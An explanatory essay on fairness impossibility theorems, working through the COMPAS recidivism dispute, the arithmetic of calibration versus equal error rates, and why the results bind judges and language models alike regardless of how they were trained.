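# Why fairness impossibility theorems bind any decision procedure, however it was trained

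## What are calibration, error rates and base rates?

Fairness impossibility theorems are mathematical results about decisions based on predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. When the predicted event is more common in one group of people than in another, imperfect predictions must fail at least one of two popular tests of fairness. The first test, calibration, requires a given prediction to mean the same thing for both groups. The second requires mistakes to occur at the same rates in both groups. The theorems cover any decision procedure, meaning anything that turns information about people into scores or decisions, such as a formula, a program that has learned from past cases, a judge, a language model or some combination of them.

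Several teams proved versions of the result in 2016 and 2017, after a public dispute over software that Florida courts were using. That dispute is still the easiest introduction to the subject because both sides used the same records.

### The COMPAS scores

The software, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), came from Northpointe, now Equivant. It turns a defendant's questionnaire answers and criminal record into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and judges in Wisconsin also saw them at sentencing.

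*Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, called the software biased against Black people, although none of the software's 137 questions asked about race. The article opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 after shoplifting from a hardware store, and later stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics from a warehouse. Two cases cannot show whether a scoring system is biased, so the reporters matched the scores of more than 7,000 people to later court records.

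A companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the method. The reporters looked for a new arrest within two years of the score, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated every score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Each defendant then falls into one of four cells, according to whether the score was above the cutoff and whether a new arrest followed. These are the counts:

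| | Black, no new arrest | Black, new arrest | White, no new arrest | White, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (not flagged) | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |
| Medium or high score (flagged) | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |

### Reading the table

The outcome is what a decision tries to predict, here a new arrest within two years. Statisticians call a person for whom it occurs a positive, even when the outcome is bad, and anyone else a negative. The 18-year-old was a false positive, since the score flagged her and no arrest followed. The man who robbed the warehouse was a false negative.

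The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Of 3,696 Black defendants, 1,901 were arrested again, a base rate of 51 percent. Among white defendants it was 39 percent.

Four more rates can be calculated from the same cells, and the dispute depends on which people go in the denominator. Two of the rates divide by the number of people with a given outcome. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom the procedure flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives whom it failed to flag. The other two divide by the number of people given a particular label. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turned out to be positives, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who turned out to be positives.

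| Rate | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | positives ÷ everyone | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | flagged negatives ÷ all negatives | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | unflagged positives ÷ all positives | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged positives ÷ all flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate | unflagged positives ÷ all unflagged | 35.0% | 28.8% |

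ProPublica based its argument on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

These rates are easy to mix up. ProPublica's reporters did so once, in a later reply to Northpointe, when they wrote that 45 percent of the Black defendants with higher-risk scores "were misclassified". The 45 percent is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who got higher-risk scores, 805 out of 1,795. Those 805 were 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants with higher-risk scores.

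### The replies

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had compared the wrong rates. A judge at a bail hearing knows the score but not the future, so the judge needs to know how often a flag turns out to be right. In ProPublica's own tables, flags were right 63 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, a small difference in the opposite direction from the alleged bias. The company described the gap in error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

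Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, came to a similar view independently of the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They reanalysed 5,278 of the Broward defendants and compared rearrest rates at each level of risk. Among those with low scores, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest. At medium risk the figures were 53 and 56 percent, and at high risk 73 and 75. Among white defendants, a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 69 percent of the time. Among Black defendants, the figure was 70 percent. Adding a defendant's race to the score did not significantly improve predictions of rearrest.

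Flores and colleagues also argued that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had tested it on people awaiting trial. They objected to grouping medium and high scores together too, but this matters less than it seems, because their own tables show the gap ProPublica found, in the same direction, with either cutoff. When they counted both medium and high scores as a flag, the false positive rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28 and 50 percent. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14 and 5 percent, and the false negative rates rose to 62 and 80 percent.

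The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then checked the whole range of cutoffs in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She found that a given COMPAS score went with about the same rearrest rate in both groups, and that flags were about equally reliable for both at any cutoff of 4 or higher. But the error rates differed between the groups across the whole range.

The two sides agreed about the numbers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says "both were right." ProPublica's reply to Northpointe granted that flags were equally reliable but argued that things look different to a defendant, especially one wrongly marked as a future criminal. Another of ProPublica's arguments was mistaken. The table shows that flagged white defendants were less likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants, 59 percent against 63. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*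 concluded the opposite because a flag raises the odds of rearrest by a factor of 2.23 for a white defendant and 1.61 for a Black one. The white odds rise by more but start from a lower base rate.

An arrest is not the same thing as a crime, and a difference in rearrest rates reflects what police and prosecutors do as well as what defendants do. ProPublica's data also contain an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica correctly dropped people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two years, but kept 998 rearrested people who should have been dropped for the same reason. Removing them cuts the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent, so the base rates and positive predictive values in the table are too high. The false positive rates cannot change, since they involve only people with no new arrest, and Barenstein found that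 the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### The criteria behind the two positions

Turning the two positions into exact criteria takes one more term. A risk score, in the strict sense, is a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that the outcome will occur. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define calibration within groups for such scores: in each group, of the people given score *s*, a share *s* are positives. In symbols, with *Y* = 1 for a positive, *S* for the score and *G* for the group,

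P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and each group *g*.

If a hundred Black defendants and a hundred white defendants all have a score of 0.3, about thirty in each group should go on to be arrested again.

Flores and colleagues tested a slightly looser condition than calibration within groups, because a COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability. They tested whether people with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in both groups. If this condition holds, replacing each score with the rearrest rate observed at that score produces scores that are calibrated within groups.

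For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart of calibration is predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive value across groups. Northpointe used this test. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the flagged people all have scores of 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the flags will be right 60 percent of the time in the first group and 90 percent in the second.

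ProPublica tested for error-rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. This criterion also has a version for scores. Balance for the negative class requires that actual negatives have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class requires the same of actual positives.

Calibration seems fair because without it the same score would mean different things for different groups, and a judge would have reason to consider a defendant's race when interpreting the score. Equal error rates also seem fair, because two people who go on to behave the same way should be equally likely to be labeled wrongly, whatever group they belong to.

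A third condition, statistical parity, requires the procedure to flag the same share of each group. Neither side asked for it, and COMPAS did not meet it. COMPAS flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. Few people defend statistical parity as a test for this kind of prediction, because even a perfect forecaster would flag unequal shares when base rates differ.

COMPAS can be adjusted to pass ProPublica's test. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* (2016) describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Predictions for white defendants were still right 59 percent of the time, but the figure for Black defendants rose from 63 to 69 percent, which widened the gap in Northpointe's measure from four points to ten. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist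 at Cornell, had hoped to close one gap without opening the other, but he and his co-authors proved that this was impossible.

### Outcomes and process

All of these criteria are outcome-level, meaning that anyone can check them from group, decision and actual outcome, without looking inside the procedure. This shared property determines how far the theorems reach. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, call such criteria observational. They note that with two groups, a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome, eight numbers determine whether each criterion is met. For COMPAS, these are the eight counts in the first table.

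A process-level criterion concerns how the procedure reaches a decision. One test is to change only the race in a person's file and see whether the decision changes. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives two others in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*: whether the procedure uses group membership as an input, and whether it applies a different cutoff to each group. Researchers still run process-level tests on COMPAS. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) assumes that race, sex and age should not directly affect the score and uses a causal model to estimate whether they do.

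A procedure can pass one kind of test and fail the other. COMPAS had no question about race, yet its error rates differed by race. Leaving race out is a limited safeguard because other answers carry some of the same information. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy drops without them. A gap in the eight numbers is also not enough to identify its cause, which may be an official's spite or an inequality that existed long before the official saw the file.

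The impossibility theorems concern only outcome-level criteria. They apply even to a procedure that passes every process-level test, and they do not imply that every procedure discriminates in the process-level sense.

COMPAS uses a formula, but a judge who reads the whole file might notice something the formula leaves out, such as that a defendant has just found steady work. A language model could also read the file and weigh everything in it together without a stated formula, which people usually call holistic judgment. Judges and language models still flag some people and not others, and some of those people will have a new arrest, so their decisions can be sorted into the same eight cells. Could decisions made this way satisfy both Northpointe and ProPublica?

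## Why can calibration and equal error rates not both hold?

Calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold when the two groups have different base rates and some of the decisions are wrong. The reason is arithmetic, which is easier to follow with round numbers than with the Broward County records.

Take two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. Half of the people in A are positives, and a fifth of the people in B. A decision procedure flags some people in both groups. Its flags are right 70 percent of the time in each group, so it meets Northpointe's test, and it misses 30 percent of the positives in each group. These figures determine all eight cells:

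| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Positives, not flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Negatives, flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Negatives, not flagged | 350 | 740 |

In A, the procedure flags 150 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In B, it flags 60 of the 800 negatives, or 7.5 percent, so a negative in A is four times as likely to be flagged.

Flagging more of B's negatives could close the gap in false positive rates. At a rate of 30 percent, B would have 240 false positives and 140 true positives, and the share of its flags that are correct would fall from 70 to 36.8 percent. Cutting A's false positive rate to 7.5 percent without missing more of its positives would also close the gap, but 90 percent of A's flags would then be correct, compared with 70 percent of B's. Alternatively, the procedure could flag far fewer people in A, both positives and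 negatives, until A's false positive rate was 7.5 percent and 70 percent of its flags were still correct. It would then miss 82.5 percent of A's positives, compared with 30 percent of B's.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova wrote down the equation that links these rates. It follows in three steps from the four cells of a single group's confusion matrix. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

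1. In a group of *N* people there are *pN* positives. The procedure flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. Of the flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of negatives, (1 − *p*)*N*. The *N* cancels.

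The result is

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This gives 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3 for group A and 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for group B, as in the table.

The first factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), is the odds of the outcome, and it depends only on the group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the other two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates must have the same ratio as their odds. The odds are 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, which is why A's false positive rate is four times B's.

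By ProPublica's counts, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had flagged defendants with equal reliability in both groups and missed equal shares of those who were arrested again, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black defendants with a new arrest, which raised the ratio by a factor of 1.38, and its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which lowered it by a factor of 0.85. So base rates account for much of the gap ProPublica found, but the split between false positives and false negatives also matters and depends partly on the cutoff.

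Chouldechova also translated the gap into penalties. Suppose a court holds flagged people for 30 days longer than everyone else. Among people who do not go on to be arrested, those in group A are then held an average of 9 extra days and those in group B 2.25, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

### Flags as evidence

The same equation, rearranged, gives a more intuitive reason for the conflict. Among flagged people, the odds of the outcome are

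PPV/(1 − PPV) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − FNR)/FPR.

A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a positive by (1 − FNR)/FPR, which depends only on error rates. If the error rates are the same in both groups, a flag is equally strong evidence in both, so groups that start from different odds end at different odds. With A's error rates, the multiplier is 2.33. A flag then raises the odds for a person in A from 1 to 2.33, a probability of 70 percent, and for a person in B from 1/4 to 0.58, or 36.8 percent. For a flag in B to be right 70 percent of the time, the multiplier there has to be 9.33, which requires a much lower false positive rate than A's.

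The multipliers that ProPublica criticized in COMPAS differed because white defendants started from lower odds of reoffending. A flag had to be stronger evidence for white defendants than for Black defendants to be about as reliable for both groups.

The textbook chapter *Classification* proves the conflict in this direction, starting from equal error rates and deriving unequal predictive values.

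### The theorem for scores

A score that grades people from 0 to 1 carries more information than a yes-or-no flag. Chouldechova's identity does not settle whether it also leaves more room for fairness, because the identity concerns predictive parity, which calibration does not guarantee.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a separate theorem for scores, using three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. The two balance conditions are fairly weak, since they compare only average scores. Even so, when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor meets all three.

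The proof uses the fact that when a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. If 100 people in the group have a calibrated score of 0.3, 30 of them are positives, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of everyone in the group add up to the number of positives. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate, which are therefore equal.

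Now let *x* be the average score of the negatives and *y* the average score of the positives. Negatives make up a share 1 − *p* of the group and positives a share *p*, so the average score of the whole group is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. Calibration then requires

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the groups give two equations in the same two unknowns. Each equation describes a straight line. For A, with *p* = 0.5, the line is *y* = 1 − *x*. For B, with *p* = 0.2, it is *y* = 1 − 4*x*. The lines meet only where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these averages mean that every negative has a score of 0 and every positive has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. Any two different base rates give the same result, because every such line passes through that point and lines with different base rates have different slopes,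 −(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The running example can serve as a test, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat a yes-or-no decision as a score with two values. Everyone gets as a score the share of positives among people in the same group with the same label. In A this is 0.7 for flagged people and 0.3 for the rest. In B it is 0.7 and 0.075. These scores are calibrated by construction, and the averages come out as follows:

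| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of negatives (*x*) | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Average score of positives (*y*) | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Each pair lies on its group's line, and both kinds of balance fail.

A calibrated score that makes errors can't have equal error rates in both groups, because the slopes differ. Calibration fixes the total of each group's scores, so raising the negatives' scores means lowering the positives'. A has one negative for every positive, so raising the negatives' average by 0.1 lowers the positives' average by 0.1. B has four negatives for every positive, so the same increase lowers the positives' average by 0.4. If a calibrated score averaged 0.1 for negatives in both groups, it would have to average 0.9 for positives in A and 0.6 in B.

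When a calibrated score makes errors in both groups, the group with the higher base rate gets a higher average score among negatives, among positives, or both. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. If the test's probabilities are accurate for each sex, then healthy women get higher estimates on average than healthy men, female carriers get higher estimates than male carriers, or both. This happens even if the test's designers had no particular view about women. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the trade-off "is not a fact about medicine" and arises whenever risk is estimated for groups with different base rates.

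Relaxing calibration does not help much. The proof never looks at individual scores, only at the average for each group, and even that requirement is stronger than necessary. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, replaced calibration with a weaker criterion, base rate tracking. It allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate, provided that the difference is the same in both groups. If that shared difference is *c*, the equation for each group becomes (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p* + *c*. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes *c* and leaves

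(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*y* − *x*) = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>.

So *y* − *x* must equal 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every negative must again get 0 and every positive must get 1. A procedure that overestimates everybody's risk by the same amount therefore faces the same constraint as a calibrated one.

### When the criteria hold only roughly

No real score is exactly calibrated or exactly balanced, so a theorem about exact equality might have little practical use. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. As the score gets closer to meeting the conditions, the base rates must be closer to equal or the predictions closer to perfect.

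Their proof contains a formula for how close. When each condition may be off by a proportion ε, the formula is

*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

If a score meets the conditions to within a tolerance ε, either the two groups' base rates lie within *f*(ε) of each other, or positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε). With a tolerance of 1 percent, *f*(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates of A and B are 0.3 apart, so a score could meet the conditions this closely only if positives in both groups averaged at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5 percent, *f*(ε) is about 0.32, which is more than the difference between A and B, so the theorem no longer restricts scores for these two groups.

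This is due more to the formula than to the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a bound that grows only in proportion to the tolerances. For a calibrated score, it implies that the average distance between score and outcome is at most the larger of the two gaps in average scores, divided by the difference in base rates. If A and B had gaps of no more than 0.05, their scores could be off by no more than 0.17 on average. The scores in the running example are off by 0.42 in A and about 0.20 in B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives the original theorem from an exact equation relating accuracy to the two kinds of unfairness.

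### A third measure

A simpler way to check whether a procedure is harsher on one group is to divide the number of people flagged by the number of actual positives in each group and compare the results. The psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed a similar criterion for educational testing in 1971, which required the two numbers to be equal in each group. The procedure at the start of the running example passes because it flags 500 people in A, which has 500 positives, and 200 in B, which has 200.

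Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, showed that this ratio conflicts with both of the other criteria. The number of flags per positive is

(1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When the error rates are equal in both groups, only the last fraction differs between them, and it is larger for the group with the lower base rate. For instance, once B's false positive rate rises to 30 percent, the procedure flags 380 people in B, where 200 are positive. That is a ratio of 1.9, while A's ratio is still 1, so equal error rates make the procedure nearly twice as harsh on B by this measure.

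Miconi derived the conflict with predictive values by swapping flags and outcomes in the same formula. His full result covers three sets of measures: the error rates, the predictive values for flagged and unflagged people, and the ratio of flags to positives. If base rates differ between groups and the procedure is neither perfect nor trivial (flagging everyone or no one), equalizing every measure in one set across groups leaves at least one measure unequal in each of the other two.

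COMPAS fits this pattern because its predictive values were roughly equal across groups, but Miconi found that its ratio of flags to positives differed. On ProPublica's counts, the ratio was 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. By this measure, the software overpredicted for Black defendants and underpredicted for white defendants. Neither Northpointe nor ProPublica had based its argument on this ratio.

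The words "whole set" matter because, as Miconi points out, a procedure can equalize single measures taken from different sets. The running example does this. A and B have the same positive predictive value, the same false negative rate and the same ratio of flags to positives. They differ in the two remaining measures, the false positive rate and the false omission rate, each of which is 30 percent for A and 7.5 percent for B. Someone who reported only the three equal measures could make the procedure look fair by every measure.

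Miconi concludes that a critic can always find a measure by which an imperfect procedure looks biased. He adds that this does not make every observed bias a mathematical artifact. The identities require inequality on at least one measure, but a prejudiced official can easily produce more than that.

### Longer checklists

Each result so far concerns a particular combination of criteria. Smola and Smola proved more generally that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a procedure is fair.

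In their framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. A finite number of averages does not generally determine a whole distribution. For example, two groups of defendants might have the same average age and average number of past arrests, while one group has more people with no arrests and more people with ten. Adding a criterion that compares the share of people with ten arrests would catch that difference, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

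Smola and Smola prove this geometrically. They represent each group's data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, using a method that gives different distributions different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in the space, and it holds when δ is perpendicular to that direction. If every criterion on a checklist holds, δ is perpendicular to all of their directions. But δ is not zero, because the groups differ, so it is not perpendicular to itself. The direction of δ is therefore another criterion, which the groups fail. This argument does not require the groups to have different base rates.

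Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that certain criteria exclude one another. Smola and Smola's theorem is more general because it applies to any finite checklist, but it establishes a different kind of limit by showing that criteria which do hold together still leave differences undetected.

To connect the two, they consider infinite checklists. Equal error rates at every possible cutoff, for example, guarantee that positives in both groups have the same distribution of scores, and that negatives do too. Call this full error-rate balance. The paper pairs it with two other properties, calibration and an identical overall distribution of scores in both groups, and shows that any two of the three conflict when base rates differ:

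- A calibrated score with full error-rate balance must be perfect.
- A score with full error-rate balance and the same overall distribution in both groups carries no information about the outcome.
- No calibrated score has the same overall distribution in both groups, since its average in each group equals the base rate.

*Classification* contains closely related versions of all three conflicts. Smola and Smola call their Pokémon theorem "the source of the classical impossibilities", which overstates the connection because their proofs of these conflicts don't need it. The proofs split each group into positives and negatives and compare averages, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

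A second result in the paper does connect them. If a calibrated score satisfies *m* error-rate criteria for each outcome, chosen to cover the directions in which scores vary most, its average distance from the outcome is at most 1/√(*m* + 1), divided by the difference in base rates. For A and B, this bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until *m* reaches 11. With 100 criteria for each outcome, it is about 0.33. The choice of criteria matters far more than their number if the aim is to force perfect prediction, since Kleinberg and colleagues need only one for each outcome, the average score.

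The Pokémon theorem also uses a very demanding definition of fairness, which counts any difference between the groups' data as a failure. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether such a difference matters depends on the decision, and that a finite checklist is enough when the data can take only finitely many values. A yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome is such a case. Once a group's base rate is known, its false positive and false negative rates determine every other rate in the table, so there are no outcome-level criteria left to discover. The difficulty in the COMPAS dispute was that the criteria already on the list could not all hold.

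## Why does it not matter how the procedure was built or trained?

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates holds for every kind of decision procedure because the proofs use only the table of counts for the two groups. If a formula, a judge and a language model produce the same table, they pass and fail the same outcome-level tests, even if they reach their decisions differently.

We can count every possible table for groups A and B. Group A has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and group B has 200 positives and 800 negatives. The procedure can't change these totals. It can flag from none to all of the people in each of these four sets, so there are 501 × 501 × 201 × 801 possible tables, or about 40 billion. Every way of deciding the 2,000 cases produces one of them.

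Only two of the 40 billion have equal error rates and also make each label equally reliable in both groups. To see why, suppose the procedure flags a share *t* of the positives and a share *f* of the negatives, the same in A as in B. The odds that a flagged person is a positive are then *t* to *f* in A and *t* to 4*f* in B, which match only if *t* or *f* is 0. The odds that an unflagged person is a positive are 1 − *t* to 1 − *f* in A and 1 − *t* to 4(1 − *f*) in B, which match only if *t* or *f* is 1. So the procedure must flag all the positives and none of the negatives, or do exactly the reverse. The reverse procedure is wrong about everybody, but anyone who swapped its labels would have a perfect predictor. (A test that covers only the flags, and ignores unflagged people, also lets through procedures whose flags are all right or all wrong.)

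A new training method can change which of these tables a model produces, but it cannot add a table to the list.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that their impossibility result holds for any method, "algorithmic or otherwise", and Miconi wrote that his covers human predictions too. Hedden agrees, although he argues that fairness does not require most of the criteria involved. His paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists machine learning, questionnaires and human judgment "or any other mechanism".

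Raghavan (2024), who proved the 2016 theorem with Kleinberg and Mullainathan, adds in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the impossibility is mathematical, not computational. No solution exists, so a faster machine or a cleverer algorithm cannot find one. Raghavan attributes the problem to the act of predicting risk, whoever or whatever does the predicting.

### How the 2016 model covers every method

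How widely these statements apply depends on the mathematical model behind them. Kleinberg and colleagues start with whatever information the procedure has about a person, which they call a feature vector. For COMPAS, this is a list of questionnaire answers and criminal records. For a language model, it could be the full text of a case file. The procedure can't distinguish between people with identical information, although some may be positives and others negatives.

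A procedure is any assignment of scores to feature vectors. It doesn't have to follow a formula, give similar people similar scores, or be explainable. It can also involve chance. For example, it might give one score to 70 percent of the people with a particular feature vector and another score to the remaining 30 percent, much as a judge's decisions might vary from day to day.

The model assumes that people whose files contain the same information have the same chance of being a positive, whichever group they belong to. This could fail if the files leave out race and race helps predict the outcome beyond what they contain. Kleinberg and colleagues split each feature vector into two versions, one for each group. People from different groups then never share a feature vector, so the assumption always holds. The theorem therefore covers procedures whether or not they use a person's race.

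In the model, the procedure also has the true chance for each feature vector. No real procedure has this information, but assuming it makes the result stronger, because if a procedure with the true chances cannot meet all the conditions, a procedure that has to estimate them cannot either.

The proof does not depend on how people came to be positives or negatives. The theorems do take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption by letting people change their behavior in response to the classifier.

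### Can holistic judgment escape?

One difference between a language model and a scoring formula is that the model may output a yes or no, or a paragraph, without ever giving a probability. The theorems still apply, because all of them cover yes-or-no decisions as well as scores.

The theorem also applies to procedures that give longer answers. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) proves a version of it for procedures with any set of possible outputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, any output changes the odds the same way a flag does.

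Suppose a model writes "moderate risk, recommend supervision" for 20 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives in both groups. This assessment doubles the odds that a person is a positive, from 1 to 2 in A and from 0.25 to 0.5 in B. The same words therefore correspond to a 67 percent chance of being a positive in A and a 33 percent chance in B.

The theorems don't assume that the procedure applies a rule, so they also bind a judge who weighs each case on its merits without applying a rule. Even if a judge decided 2,000 cases for 2,000 unrelated reasons, the decisions could still be counted in the table.

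One could also deny that the decision is a prediction. Raghavan describes legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's view that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. If a judge sentenced on that basis, a researcher could still compare the sentences with later arrests, and the same arithmetic would apply to the resulting table. But it would be unclear why the judge should want to satisfy either criterion, since both compare decisions with an outcome the judge was not trying to predict. This objection makes the theorem less relevant without refuting it. The objection is weak for a loan decision that depends on whether the borrower will repay.

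A stronger objection is that a procedure could use richer evidence, because the theorem does assume that some decisions are wrong. Reading the whole file can reduce errors, but the theorem applies as long as any remain. Suppose a procedure reported each defendant's exact chance of a new arrest. Its scores would be calibrated in both groups by definition. If the base rates differed and some outcomes remained uncertain, the scores would fail at least one of the balance conditions. So the conflict can arise even when the scores are exact and the procedure is unprejudiced.

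When files are long, no two are likely to be identical, so each feature vector belongs to one person, and the share of positives among people with that file is either 0 or 1. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem makes an exception for data that allow perfect prediction, and these data formally qualify, because some function from files to outcomes gets everyone right. But nobody knows that function in advance, and the proof also restricts the scores that the procedure actually gives. A model that makes any errors therefore fails at least one of the theorem's conditions, however much information it uses.

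### Answers that vary from run to run

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) shows two chains of reasoning about one defendant with no prior charges. In one, the model treated race as neutral and concluded that the risk was low. In the other, it cited higher reoffending rates among young Black men and concluded that the risk was high.

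Each run over a set of defendants has its own table, so the theorem applies to each run. It also applies to the expected counts over many runs, because Kleinberg and colleagues allow random assignments. Hedden prefers to define the criteria by expected rates, since a procedure can pass or fail a test in a particular set of cases by luck. Even by luck, though, a procedure can't satisfy a combination of criteria that no possible table satisfies.

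Averages over several runs can hide the conflict, though. Suppose a model decides group B's cases twice. In one run it flags 80 of the 200 positives and none of the negatives. In the other it flags all 200 positives and 480 of the 800 negatives. Its average false positive and false negative rates are both 30 percent, the same as A's. Its positive predictive values are 100 percent and 29 percent, which average 65 percent, close to A's 70. But this average gives the same weight to a run with 80 flags as to a run with 680. Across both runs, 280 of the 760 flags were right, or 37 percent. An evaluator should therefore pool the flags from all runs before calculating how often they are right.

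A majority vote over many runs is itself a procedure with its own table. It may be more accurate than a single run, but it is not necessarily more balanced. In Hall and colleagues' experiment on moderating comments that mention religion, a majority vote over 32 runs widened the gap in error rates.

### What training can change

A developer could also train a model to value both kinds of fairness, for example by rewarding it for coming closer to meeting both criteria. The model might become more accurate and distribute its remaining errors differently, but the theorem would still apply to those errors because the training changes none of its premises.

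In their main experiment, Hall and colleagues trained a small language model to detect bias in another model's reasoning, using 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as biased or unbiased. The other model then reasoned about each case 32 times, and answers from less biased reasoning counted more in the final vote. On the COMPAS data, this reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25 to 75 percent without reducing accuracy.

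The fairness measures in that experiment were all error rates, so the results do not show whether the gap between groups in the reliability of flags grew or shrank. If the method had equalized both error rates across groups, the odds that a flag was right would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, given the base rates in ProPublica's data. Even then, giving less weight to reasoning that treats race as evidence of dangerousness would be an improvement by a process-level criterion, and the theorems do not limit improvements of that kind.

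Training can also change which outcome-level criterion fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and scores that are calibrated by construction. At every shared cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Using a separate cutoff for each group can equalize the error rates, but flags are then no longer equally reliable in both groups.

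Elzayn and Goldin study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They show that a score's accuracy and the difference between the groups fix a net total of miscalibration and imbalance, which they call the total unfairness budget. Retraining a model without changing its accuracy can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and the total grows if the model becomes less accurate. To reduce both kinds, a developer has to make the predictions more accurate.

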